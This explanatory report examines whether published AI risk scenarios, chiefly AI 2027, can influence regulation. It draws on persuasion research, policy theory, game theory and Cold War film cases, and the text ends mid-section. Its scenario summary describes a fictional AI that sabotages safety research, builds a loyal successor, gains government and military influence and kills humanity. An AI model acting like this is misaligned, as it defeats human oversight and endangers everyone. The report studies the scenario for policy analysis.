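# Public AI risk scenarios and their effect on policy and international regulation

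## What AI risk scenarios are and how they are meant to influence regulation

*AI 2027* is a detailed story about how artificial intelligence might develop from mid-2025 onwards and end in disaster. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, published it online on 3 April 2025. It is the best-known AI risk scenario, a published, step-by-step account of a possible future in which advanced AI causes serious harm or narrowly avoids it. Supporters of such scenarios hope for a wake-up call effect, in which governments that had neglected the risk take notice and begin to regulate AI, preferably together.

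Five people wrote AI 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, worked on scenario planning at OpenAI before resigning in 2024. Eli Lifland is a top-ranked competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen founded an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was finishing his degrees at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the others' material in a livelier style.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company invented to avoid singling out a real firm. In the scenario, its competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain wants to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks. It trains AI systems to do AI research, then uses each system to build the next one faster. The early chapters each cover several months and the later ones a single month, because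 more happens in each month as the story progresses.

In early 2027 the systems take over OpenBrain's coding, and China steals one of them. By September the company has Agent-4, a better AI researcher than any human. Its safety staff suspect that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it has goals its makers never intended. One clue is that copies of Agent-4 with random noise added do better on some of the safety research, as if the original had been quietly sabotaging it. The staff have no proof, and DeepCent, the leading Chinese developer in the story, is only two months behind. A joint committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits in two at this decision.

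In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. OpenBrain applies some quick fixes, which fail, and Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself. This successor is a superintelligence, an AI better than the best humans at essentially every mental task. Officials come to depend on its advice, spread it through the government and the military, and let it direct an enormous build-up of robots. Once there are enough robots, it kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, which the AI Futures Project's *Summary* also sketches, the United States merges its leading AI projects, brings in outside researchers and switches to a design whose reasoning people can read. Humans stay in control, but the resulting superintelligence answers only to a small committee of OpenBrain executives and officials, who luckily use it well.

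### The making of AI 2027

*AI 2027* was written one period at a time, starting from the present. Its authors wrote the first period, asked what would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again, many times. They say they had no particular ending in mind, and the one they reached was the race ending. They wrote the slowdown branch afterwards because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. In *Footnotes*, the notes to the online version, Kokotajlo and Lifland admit that this was harder because they had to steer a rather difficult situation towards a good result.

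The drafts drew on feedback from over 100 people, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and technical AI work, and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments and companies in a crisis. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, a session lasts four hours and suits eight to fourteen players. It begins in April 2027 of the scenario, just after an American company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. Past players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as journalists and congressional staffers. Most sessions end with somebody building superintelligence, and a few have escalated into a third world war.

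AI 2027 states in its foreword that its "goal is predictive accuracy" and that it is not a recommendation or an exhortation. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy. They reject this practice and hope that what they describe never happens. An appendix adds that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation either. Kokotajlo and colleagues prefer slowing down to racing, but they do not endorse many of the other choices in either branch.

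Only the race ending is a prediction in the full sense, because it emerged from the authors' best guesses, while they built the slowdown ending to come out well. Besides aiming for accuracy, they say in the same foreword that they hope to start a broad conversation about how to steer towards good futures. These two aims are in some tension, because the prediction will turn out wrong if the warning leads governments to change course.

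### Scenarios, forecasts, letters and fiction

A forecast states how likely something is to happen by a given date and can later be scored, while a scenario tells one story through to the end. This difference has caused confusion about *AI 2027*. When it was published, its authors' modal year for AGI, the single year they thought most likely, was 2027. Their medians, the years by which they gave AGI an even chance of having arrived, ran from 2028 to 2035. The mode and medians are compatible because a spread of possible dates can peak early and still have a long tail. But readers who take the title as a forecast will think the authors were more confident than they were, so a clarifying note was added to the foreword in November 2025. Detail adds to the confusion, because each extra event makes a story more vivid but less likely to come true in full.

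An open letter makes a short demand, such as the 2023 call for a six-month pause in training the largest AI systems, and its influence comes mostly from its signatories. *AI 2027*, by contrast, makes no demands. Unlike a published scenario, a tabletop exercise has no fixed plot and reaches only the dozen or so people in the room. Fiction is the closest to a scenario, but Kokotajlo distinguished the two in an earlier blog post. He wrote that most stories "are written backwards", meaning that the author picks an ending and arranges events to reach it, whereas real events unfold forwards and not in order to entertain anyone or prove a point. This distinction is about how the two are written, and readers may not be able to tell the finished products apart.

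Some academic definitions of a scenario are looser than this, and others are stricter. The US government climate report *Global-Change Scenarios* has one of the loosest, "a description of potential future conditions" that helps people make decisions under uncertainty. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) reviews more than 400 full and partial definitions and combines their common elements. It defines a scenario as a possible and plausible story about the future and the outside forces at work in it, which belongs to a set of meaningful alternatives. *AI 2027* meets all of these criteria except perhaps the last, since its two endings share everything up to the committee's vote. The AI Futures Project has since added variations, such as *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which OpenBrain has two strong rivals only a month behind.

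The Centre for Future Generations produced a set of AI scenarios for policymakers. Its researchers listed 25 factors that could shape the future of AI and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold and whether developers have a reliable way to give AI their goals. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. The team discarded combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, then grouped the rest into about ten typical futures, which it describes as "not predictive". A minister who reads them all learns how wide the uncertainty is, but will probably be less shaken than by reading a single scenario that ends in human extinction.

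### From nuclear war to AI

The method comes from Cold War military planning. RAND, a research organisation founded in 1946 to work for the US Air Force, ran war games in which people played the generals on opposing sides. *The Methodological Basis for Low Carbon Scenarios* (Hughes, 2011) credits RAND strategist Herman Kahn with borrowing the word "scenario" from the film industry. Kahn used scenarios to think through nuclear war. He argued that people had to study it seriously, however unpleasant it was, to learn how to avoid it or how more people might survive it.

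In *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn and Wiener (1967) defined scenarios as attempts to describe "a hypothetical sequence of events" that could plausibly lead to some situation. The first use they gave was calling attention, "sometimes dramatically and persuasively", to possibilities that people would otherwise leave out, so the hope that scenarios might alert people is about as old as the method. A drawback they saw was that scenarios may do little or nothing for the possibilities they leave out. When critics objected that scenarios could be unrealistic enough to mislead, Kahn and Wiener replied that nobody was using them to predict. Kokotajlo and his co-authors have given up that defence, because they want people to be able to check years later who was right.

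France had a separate tradition, called *La Prospective*, which began in 1957 and served national planning. Its founders cared more about describing a desirable future that different groups in society would work towards than about predicting what would happen. Large companies then took up scenarios in both countries. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) traces their adoption in America and Britain to planners who had lost faith in forecasts that simply extended recent trends. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2014) recounts how, at Shell and General Electric in the early 1970s, "scenario" came to mean one of several alternative end states, regardless of the steps that led there. *AI 2027* returns to Kahn's older sense, in which a scenario's purpose is to describe the steps. Fosbrook argues that by the mid-1980s companies trusted scenarios largely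 because of the personal authority of the people who presented them. Much of the trust in *AI 2027* likewise rests on its lead author's record.

That record is mainly one blog post, *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), published on 6 August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, assumed it was true, wrote 2023 on top of it, and continued this way to 2026. He meant to go on until the story reached some final outcome, good or bad, and *AI 2027* in effect continues that work. He complained that serious talk about AI was too abstract, and he expected events to depart from his version quickly, but in many respects they didn't. The post anticipated chatbots, American controls on chip exports to China and training runs costing $100 million. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right" and then listed exceptions,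 including that the chip controls came in 2022 rather than 2024 and that AI mastered the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than he predicted. Alexander is a co-author of *AI 2027* and hardly neutral, but the misses he lists are specific enough to check.

Hughes found that writers on the subject often sort scenarios into the probable, the preferable and the merely possible, and recent AI scenarios include all three kinds. *AI 2027* presents its scenario as probable. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe a future they would prefer, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The 2026 Citrini report, from an investment research firm, is a thought exercise about what could happen to jobs and markets if AI works very well. *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film, shows swarms of small drones that pick out and kill people without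 a human operator.

### From a document to an agreement

For any of these to lead to international regulation, a good many things have to happen in turn:

1. People see the document, or hear about it.
2. They believe it, at least enough to change their view of the risk.
3. They rank AI higher among the problems they want solved.
4. Officials take the issue up and spend time on it.
5. A government acts.
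6. Several governments agree to act together.

The third step concerns salience, which is how important people consider an issue compared with others. Salience is separate from their opinion on the issue. Someone can believe advanced AI is very dangerous, say so in a poll, and still vote based on housing prices.

The last two steps can produce either legally binding rules, such as statutes and treaties, or voluntary commitments, such as summit declarations and company safety pledges. Governments and companies can abandon voluntary commitments without breaking any law. The Centre for Future Generations describes a demanding version of step six, in which at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, adopt a binding framework that restricts the development of AI models above some threshold.

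Evidence that one step happened is only weak evidence that the next one did. Rodriguez and Cox's report that millions of people read *AI 2027*, including US Vice President JD Vance, is evidence for the first step. Experiments and surveys can test whether those readers believed it, and polls that ask people to name the country's biggest problem can measure whether they then cared more about AI than about inflation. A senator who quotes a scenario in a hearing has taken the issue up, but may have held the same view for years. A law passed six months after publication may be entirely the result of some other event. Even if each of the six steps had a 70% chance of happening, given that the earlier ones had, all six would happen only about 12% of the time. That figure is only an illustration, and officials can skip steps. For example, a congressional staffer who has spent four hours playing out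 the collapse of OpenBrain can act without waiting for public opinion to change.

*AI 2027* contains a fictional version of this chain. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo about Agent-4 to the *New York Times*. The public turns against OpenBrain, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, and Congress issues subpoenas. The White House tightens its control of the company. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. In the race ending, China then offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty, and most of the American public favours talks. But OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why the country should stop when it is winning, and the President agrees with them, so five steps of the chain roughly hold and the sixth fails.

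In the story, something an AI system actually did sets all this off, not a published scenario. The AI Futures Project's best guess in 2025 was therefore that even a frightening leak about a real system would not lead to an international agreement. It has not become much more hopeful since. In the foreword to *AI 2040*, it recommends the deal between Washington and Beijing but does not expect it to happen. The Centre for Future Generations is a little more encouraging about public pressure, and thinks a backlash would make a multilateral agreement more likely. However, it is describing a huge backlash, in which over 70% of the public in the United States, Europe and China wants AI progress stopped altogether. Both forecasts are informed guesses rather than evidence.

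A scenario can also lead its readers to the wrong policy. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that the leading narratives about AI, including warnings of extinction, present its course as predetermined and so narrow the range of policies that seem possible. An official who finishes *AI 2027* convinced that superintelligence is close and that China is two months behind has a reason to negotiate, but also a reason to hurry. In the scenario's race ending, the oversight committee chooses to hurry.

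## Theories of how a story about the future could change policy

A scenario could lead to an international agreement if people read and believe it, and officials then take up the issue and make rules. Psychologists study the first steps, and their research on persuasion suggests that a vivid story can change readers' beliefs even when they know it is made up. Political scientists study the later steps, and their research on policy change suggests that governments rarely act on events that have not happened. Both could be right, in which case a scenario would change what many people believe but lead to few laws.

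### Absorption and distance

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, proposed that stories persuade people differently from arguments. People following an argument check its claims against what they already know, while people absorbed in a story focus their attention, feelings and mental images on its events and temporarily become less aware of facts that contradict it. Green and Brock call this absorption "transportation". They expected it to change beliefs because absorbed readers argue back less, experience the events almost as if they had lived through them, and become attached to the characters.

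Green and Brock ran four experiments, with between 69 and 274 participants each. In the first three, people read a true story about a little girl whom a psychiatric patient stabs to death in a shopping mall, then filled out a 15-item questionnaire that measured how absorbed they were. More absorbed readers agreed more with the beliefs the story implied and noticed fewer false notes in it. In the fourth experiment, which used a different story, some participants received reading instructions that reduced their absorption, and their agreement with the story fell too. This suggests that the earlier results weren't only due to some readers being more impressionable to begin with.

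Labelling a story as fact or fiction made almost no difference. If the same is true of *AI 2027*, the careful statements in its foreword about what is and isn't a prediction probably have little effect on a reader absorbed in the plot. However, its main actors are a company, a committee and a series of numbered AI systems, so readers have less to get attached to than in a story about a murdered child. They may also absorb any of the beliefs it implies, and could come away worried about misaligned AI, Chinese spies, or both.

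A related idea is psychological distance, or how remote a risk feels. *Climate Change From a Distance* lists four dimensions: when an event happens, where, to whom, and whether it happens at all. People think about distant events more abstractly. A month-by-month scenario set two years ahead is close in time, and its detail can make it feel more likely than it is. It does much less to make the risk feel personal, because the only event in the story that involves the reader is the death of everyone.

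In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether making a risk feel closer changes people's opinions about policy. They built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives after something has gone wrong. About 1,000 people took part in an experiment on cuts to science funding, and about 900 in one on a cyberattack on satellites. Compared with reading a ready-made story, writing a personal one made the two risks feel closer by almost the same amount, 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Support for the relevant policies rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding. People who already knew something about science funding hardly changed their views on it. A risk can therefore feel closer without much more support for government action, and legislators who have followed AI for years may be among the hardest to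 persuade.

### Fear with and without a remedy

Extinction scenarios are frightening as well as absorbing. Witte's extended parallel process model, described in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995), explains step by step how people respond to frightening messages. People first judge how severe the harm would be and how likely they are to suffer it. If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, they do nothing. Witte's example is radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses and causes lung cancer. In 1988 American health authorities said that 80 million households should test for it. The tests were simple and inexpensive, but most people did not feel at risk, and few tested.

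If the threat does seem serious, people become afraid and then judge efficacy, which Witte divides into response efficacy, whether a protective action works, and self-efficacy, whether they can carry it out. This judgment determines whether they deal with the danger or only with their fear. Someone who believes that sunscreen prevents skin cancer, and that they can use it properly, tries to control the danger, while someone who believes it is too late for sunscreen controls their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the risk or resenting the message. How strongly people respond in either case depends on how serious the threat seems.

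The model has a critical point at which perceived threat begins to outweigh perceived efficacy. When people have moderate confidence in a remedy, scarier messages motivate them more up to this point. Beyond it, they give up. Witte thinks nuclear fallout and reactor accidents are already past this point for most people. After Chernobyl, European governments tried to reassure the public that their own reactors were safe. But in a poll near two French nuclear power stations, only 11% of respondents wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what would protect them if one happened.

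The race ending of *AI 2027* presents almost nothing but threat, since the harm is as severe as it could be and every reader is a victim. The slowdown ending supplies some response efficacy, because slowing down keeps humans in control, though the good outcome depends partly on luck. It gives ordinary readers very little self-efficacy, because a committee of ten makes the crucial decision and voters have nothing to do. *AI 2040* has a fuller plan but does not expect governments to follow it. The same document could leave a voter feeling helpless but move a senator to act, because a senator can call a hearing or draft a bill.

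Witte developed the model for situations where people protect themselves, and it does not apply perfectly to politics. For instance, Witte counts angry protests by people who live next to a nuclear reactor as a way of controlling fear, but a campaigner who wants stricter regulation would count them as a success.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). This means the average person who saw the more frightening message ended up closer to its position than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 for messages that included a statement that the recommended action works or that people can carry it out, and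 0.21 for those that did not.

This supports only part of Witte's model. Efficacy seems to matter, but messages without it still worked about half as well. The model implies that people should reject such messages when the threat is serious. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired. Results from single experiments vary widely, though. One by Wong and Cappella produced an effect of −0.01 with low efficacy and 0.81 with high efficacy, as Witte would expect. In another, Witte and Morrison told people that condoms were effective and easy to use, but the effect was still −0.32. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, some researchers still argue that fear appeals trigger defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases.

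High levels of fear worked no better than moderate ones. This comparison is based on only 21 samples, but if it holds for AI, a story in which everyone dies may persuade people no better than one about a serious accident.

These results may not apply to AI policy. Four in five of the samples concerned health, and only 13 concerned the environment or society. The average participant was about 23 years old. Fear appeals also worked better for one-off actions, such as getting a vaccination, than for repeated ones, whereas regulating AI takes years of effort. Changing attitudes also may not change behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions, but only one study had measured behaviour, and that study found no difference in how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

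Other objections are specific to extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that reminders of death make people defensive, and that most people can't relate an AI takeover to their own lives. They add that people underestimate exponential growth, which makes *AI 2027* seem unrealistic and easy to dismiss. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group that would rather campaign on jobs and children. Their claim about death is hard to reconcile with the meta-analysis, in which messages that mentioned death usually worked and several predictions drawn from the same theory failed. The point about personal relevance is stronger, because Witte's model also predicts that people ignore threats that seem irrelevant to them.

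### Policy windows and focusing events

Even officials who believe a scenario have many other problems competing for their time. The political scientist John Kingdon explained in 1984 how some of these problems get attention. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes his theory as three streams that flow through government largely independently. The problem stream consists of the conditions that officials regard as problems. The policy stream consists of proposals, which experts develop and criticise whether or not anyone wants them yet. The politics stream includes elections, interest groups and the public mood. An issue has a chance of changing policy when the three streams meet in a brief policy window, which a crisis or a change of government might open. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that many windows open, but most close before anyone can use them.

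Reaching the agenda does not guarantee that a proposal becomes law. Later versions of the theory, which Signé reviews, add a second window in which politicians bargain over whether to adopt a proposal, and a veto or a lack of votes can stop it there. Signé also cites research by Schiff, which found that public attention to AI on social media influenced the agenda of Congress when people discussed the economic side of AI, but not when they discussed its ethics. On that evidence, a scenario about mass unemployment should be more likely to reach the agenda of Congress than one about human extinction.

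Kingdon thought that problems usually need a push, which he called a focusing event. His broad definition covered crises and disasters, policymakers' personal experiences, and even "a powerful symbol that catches on" (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021, *During Disaster*). A famous scenario might qualify as a symbol. But Birkland (2018) considers this definition too broad, and his narrower one has become the standard in research on disasters. He defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, affects a definable place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time.

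A scenario meets this definition only in part. It suggests future harm, but extinction would not be limited to one place or community, and people come across a document at different times over months or years. More importantly, a scenario can't show that existing rules have failed. After a disaster, there are victims who can testify and causes to investigate, and nobody can claim that it would never happen. DeLeo and colleagues give the example of the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. A sceptical legislator can reply that *AI 2027* describes just one possible future, as its authors would agree.

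Even real disasters often fail to change policy. School shootings in the United States get enormous attention but seldom lead to new policy, partly because rival groups quickly offer competing explanations and solutions. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) likewise describes groups trying to expand or contain an issue after an event. DeLeo and colleagues add that opportunities for policy change tend to open as experience of a problem accumulates, rather than after a single event. Dangers that experts can see coming, such as pandemics, usually reach the policy agenda through indicators like case counts. AI risk might reach it the same way, and officials could then use a scenario to learn which indicators to watch, such as how much AI research is done by AI systems.

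Scenarios could also affect policy by preparing ideas before a policy window opens. Attention can shift to a problem overnight, but a workable proposal takes far longer to develop. Kingdon wrote that successful policy entrepreneurs, the people who push proposals through, "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand" (quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*). Signé distinguishes them from problem brokers, who try to get a condition recognised as a public problem without proposing solutions. *AI 2027* is mostly problem brokering, while *AI 2040* offers something closer to a solution.

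A scenario that officials have read may also affect how they interpret a real incident, such as those of 2026. One official may see a software fault, while a colleague who remembers Agent-4 sees an early sign of AI escaping human control and asks for a different law. This is probably the most plausible way for a scenario to influence policy, but it is hard to prove because the incident would have drawn attention without the scenario. Better evidence would be a bill that borrows an unusual proposal from the scenario, or officials who explain an incident in the scenario's terms.

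### Why shared alarm may not produce an agreement

An international agreement adds another difficulty. Suppose two governments can each restrain their AI developers or let them race. The invented numbers below show how much a government might value each outcome, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Outcome for the government | If it sees little danger | If it fears losing control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival restrains | 4 | 3 |
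| Both restrain | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It restrains and its rival races | 1 | 1 |

A government that sees little danger does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If both governments see little danger, both race and each gets a payoff of 2, although each could have had 3 if both had shown restraint. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the classic example of a collective action problem, in which choices that make sense for each party leave all of them worse off.

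A scenario that convinced both governments of the danger would move them to the right-hand column. Each would prefer to restrain if the other did, but would still rather race than restrain alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If *p* is the probability that the rival restrains, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is the better choice only if *p* is above 50%, so two governments that are both convinced of the danger can still race because neither trusts the other to restrain.

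Verification reduces how much the two sides need to trust each other. If inspectors could detect cheating early enough for the side that held back to catch up, restraining alone would be less disastrous. Raising the value of restraining alone from 1 to 1.8 makes restraint worthwhile once *p* is above about 17%.

A scenario could influence policy by changing beliefs about the danger, beliefs about what rivals believe, or the prospects for verification. A public document has an advantage over a secret briefing because the US and Chinese governments can each know that the other has read it. A scenario can also improve the prospects for verification by persuading governments to pay for technology to inspect data centres.

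*AI 2027* could strengthen the case for an international agreement or for a race. It makes the danger vivid, but its portrayal of China gives an American reader little reason to expect Chinese restraint, and its slowdown ending suggests that a careful American project could build superintelligence and survive. A government certain that superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever built it, would have nothing to gain from racing. But an agreement is much harder if each government trusts its own developers to be careful and doubts that its rival's will be.

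### What each theory predicts

- If transportation matters, the most absorbed readers should move furthest towards a scenario's beliefs, including its beliefs about China, and disclaimers should make little difference.
- If psychological distance matters, scenarios that are close in time and personally relevant should make AI risk feel nearer. Support for regulation should rise less consistently, and mostly among people new to the subject.
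- On Witte's model, scenarios with a credible remedy should lead to action, and those without one to avoidance, denial or anger. Tannenbaum and colleagues' results suggest that scenarios without a remedy should still persuade people, but less.
- On Kingdon's theory, little legislation should follow publication until a crisis or an election opens a window. Bills should then appear quickly and resemble proposals that were already in circulation.
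- On Birkland's account of focusing events, real incidents with identifiable victims should move governments more than any scenario, and repeated incidents should move them more than a single one.
- If the collective action problem is the main obstacle, alarm should produce national rules and voluntary declarations well before any binding treaty, and governments should sign binding limits only when they trust their rivals or can check on them.

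## Earlier cases: nuclear war, climate change and autonomous weapons

People have tried to warn governments with stories about the future before, and some of those stories reached a much larger audience than *AI 2027*. The American films *The Day After* and *WarGames* (both 1983) were about nuclear war, *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) was about climate change, and *Slaughterbots* (2017) was about weapons that choose their own targets. Researchers surveyed some of the audiences, and enough time has passed to check what governments did afterwards.

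### The Day After

*The Day After*, a television film that ABC broadcast on 20 November 1983, shows a nuclear attack on Kansas City and the surrounding area. Many of the people who survive the explosions slowly die of radiation sickness. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) puts the audience at about 100 million, with the film on in 46% of American homes that had a television and 62% of those watching television at the time. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) gives a lower figure of over 80 million, which is still about a third of the population at the time.

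Lowry writes in *How 'The Day After' brought Americans together* that White House officials feared the film would weaken the country's resolve and perhaps cause panic. As soon as the film ended, Secretary of State George Shultz went on ABC to defend the administration's nuclear policy.

Many people expected the film to turn Americans against the arms race. On the evening it aired, Crossen and colleagues phoned random samples of people across the country, some before the film and others after it. Attitudes hardly changed. The short interval made it unlikely that other news would distort the comparison, but the survey captured only first reactions, and some of the people called after the film had probably just listened to Shultz.

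In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast of *The Day After* and again afterwards. Their questions included how much people thought about nuclear war and whether they believed their own political actions could help prevent one. They concluded that press reports of the opinion polls had understated the film's effect, because it affected how people thought about nuclear war more than which policies they supported. Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman, who interviewed a panel of people before and after the film for a 1985 article in the *Journal of Politics*, also found that worry and attention changed more than opinions about defence. Since people chose whether to watch, both studies had to separate the film's effects from existing differences between viewers and non-viewers.

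This is roughly the split between salience and opinion. Even the gain in salience may not have lasted, and the film may not have made nuclear war seem more likely. Powell, in a master's thesis on the nuclear fears of the period, found that the share of Americans who expected a nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and was already falling when *The Day After* appeared. Despite the enormous attention the film received, the threat seemed no closer afterwards.

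A better argument for the film's influence concerns President Reagan. Craig (2023) recounts in *The Day After* that Reagan asked to see the film at Camp David about a month before the broadcast, over his chief of staff's objections. Reagan wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". Craig argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, produced "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". Lowry thinks the film almost certainly helped end the Cold War sooner.

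Some evidence supports this. In March 1983 Reagan had called the Soviet Union "the focus of evil in the modern world". In January 1984, eight weeks after the broadcast, he gave a speech about the interests Americans and Soviets shared. He also recalled in his memoirs that a Pentagon briefing on nuclear war in autumn 1983 had resembled the film in several ways.

But the rest of the diary entry, which Mental Floss quotes at greater length, supports the argument less. Reagan did not know whether the film would help the "anti-nukes". He concluded that the country had to do everything it could to have a deterrent and to make sure that nuclear war never happened. He had believed both for years, and he was building more weapons because he thought the country needed a deterrent.

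When people credit the film with a treaty, they usually mean the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty came four years after the film, and much else happened before the film and during those four years.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1981 | Reagan proposes that both sides give up their intermediate-range missiles |
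| June 1982 | Hundreds of thousands of people march against nuclear weapons in New York |
| September 1983 | The Soviet Union shoots down a Korean airliner, and its warning system later reports an American missile launch that never happened |
| October 1983 | Reagan watches *The Day After* |
| Early November 1983 | A NATO exercise leads the Soviet Union to prepare for a real attack |
| 20 November 1983 | ABC broadcasts the film |
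| 23 November 1983 | Soviet negotiators walk out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles |
| January 1984 | Reagan gives his more conciliatory speech |
| March 1985 | Mikhail Gorbachev becomes Soviet leader |
| December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the INF Treaty |

Process tracing can test a causal claim about a single case by looking for the evidence that each step in the causal chain should have left. If the film had changed American policy, Reagan's proposals after it should differ from those before it. On intermediate-range missiles they differ little, since the treaty largely enacted what he had proposed two years before he saw the film. The larger change was in Moscow, where Gorbachev accepted terms that earlier Soviet leaders had refused.

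Reagan had other reasons to be frightened. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* describes his accelerated course in nuclear command in mid-November 1981, which included a flight on the aircraft from which he would have directed a war. WNYC Studios' *The Day After, Today* sets the film among the crises of autumn 1983, any of which could have alarmed a president more than a television drama. The Open University's *The Day After 40 years on* traces the growing public pressure to the breakdown of détente (the earlier easing of tensions between the superpowers) and to fears that a nuclear war could begin by accident.

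The film probably added to Reagan's existing fear of nuclear war and may have made him more willing to express it in public. It is much harder to credit the film with a treaty, since the INF negotiations collapsed right after the broadcast.

### WarGames

*WarGames* came out in June 1983, five months before *The Day After*. In *WarGames*, a teenager breaks into a military computer, thinks he has found a game, and almost starts a nuclear war. The armed forces have given this computer control of their missile launches, and it can't distinguish a simulation from a real war.

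Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June, according to TWZ's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*. MEL Magazine reports that at a meeting about defence a few days later, he put down his index cards, asked whether anyone had seen the film, and explained the whole plot to experts who were trying not to smirk. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen.

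According to the journalist Fred Kaplan (2016), Vessey returned a week later and told the President that "the problem is much worse than you think". Kaplan writes that Reagan's question led to a series of memos and studies in different parts of the government. Fifteen months later, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), a classified order on the security of telecommunications and computer systems.

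This is the most direct documented link between a film and a government rule in any of these cases. The record includes a dated screening, a question to a named official, his or her answer, a paper trail and an order on the same subject. Nobody has found anything comparable for *The Day After*. However, the account depends heavily on Kaplan, and most later articles repeat him, so their number adds little confirmation.

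/Film's *Why Ronald Reagan Was Terrified Of A Beloved '80s Movie* notes that the engineer Willis Ware had been warning about computer security for over a decade. Ware worked at RAND, as Herman Kahn had, and he advised the screenwriters of *WarGames*. The film therefore brought Reagan a warning that his own government's contractors had been giving for years. When Reagan asked about it, there were people who could tell him what was wrong and what to do about it, as Kingdon's theory would predict.

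Real hackers also contributed to the interest in Washington. In the summer of 1983 the FBI tracked down the 414s, a group of young people from Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. One of them testified to Congress that September. In its report on a computer crime bill the following year, a House committee mentioned *WarGames* as a realistic picture of what a home computer could do. The film and the break-ins each made the other easier to believe, and it is impossible to say how much of the interest came from each.

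The resulting directive, NSDD-145, was modest compared with an international agreement. It bound the federal government, and Reagan could sign it without a vote in Congress, public support or the consent of any other country. Because it was classified, most of the film's audience never heard of it. The directive gave the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, a leading role in protecting civilian computers. Many in Congress objected, and in the Computer Security Act of 1987 Congress gave responsibility for most unclassified federal systems to a civilian agency instead.

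Reagan also focused on a side issue in the plot. The most famous line in *WarGames*, "the only winning move is not to play", is about nuclear war, and much of the story concerns the danger of letting a machine decide when to launch. The directive instead dealt with break-ins, which the government could act against on its own and at a reasonable cost. An official who reads *AI 2027* could easily do the same, by ordering better protection against Chinese spies at American data centres without addressing whether to build superintelligence.

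### The Day After Tomorrow

*The Day After Tomorrow*, which is unrelated to the 1983 film *The Day After*, opened in May 2004. In it, global warming shuts down the ocean currents that warm the North Atlantic, and a new ice age begins across much of the northern hemisphere within days. Climate scientists take the weakening of these currents seriously, but they expect it to happen over decades or longer.

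Anthony Leiserowitz, then at the research institute Decision Research, surveyed Americans about the film for a 2004 article in *Environment*. He estimated that about 21 million adults, or one in ten, saw it in the cinema. Among these viewers, 49% said it had made them more worried about global warming, 42% said it had made no difference, and 1% said it had made them less worried. Viewers were also more concerned about global warming than people who had not seen the film, even after Leiserowitz controlled for age, education and politics. The film received more than ten times as much news coverage as the 2001 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the main scientific assessment of the time.

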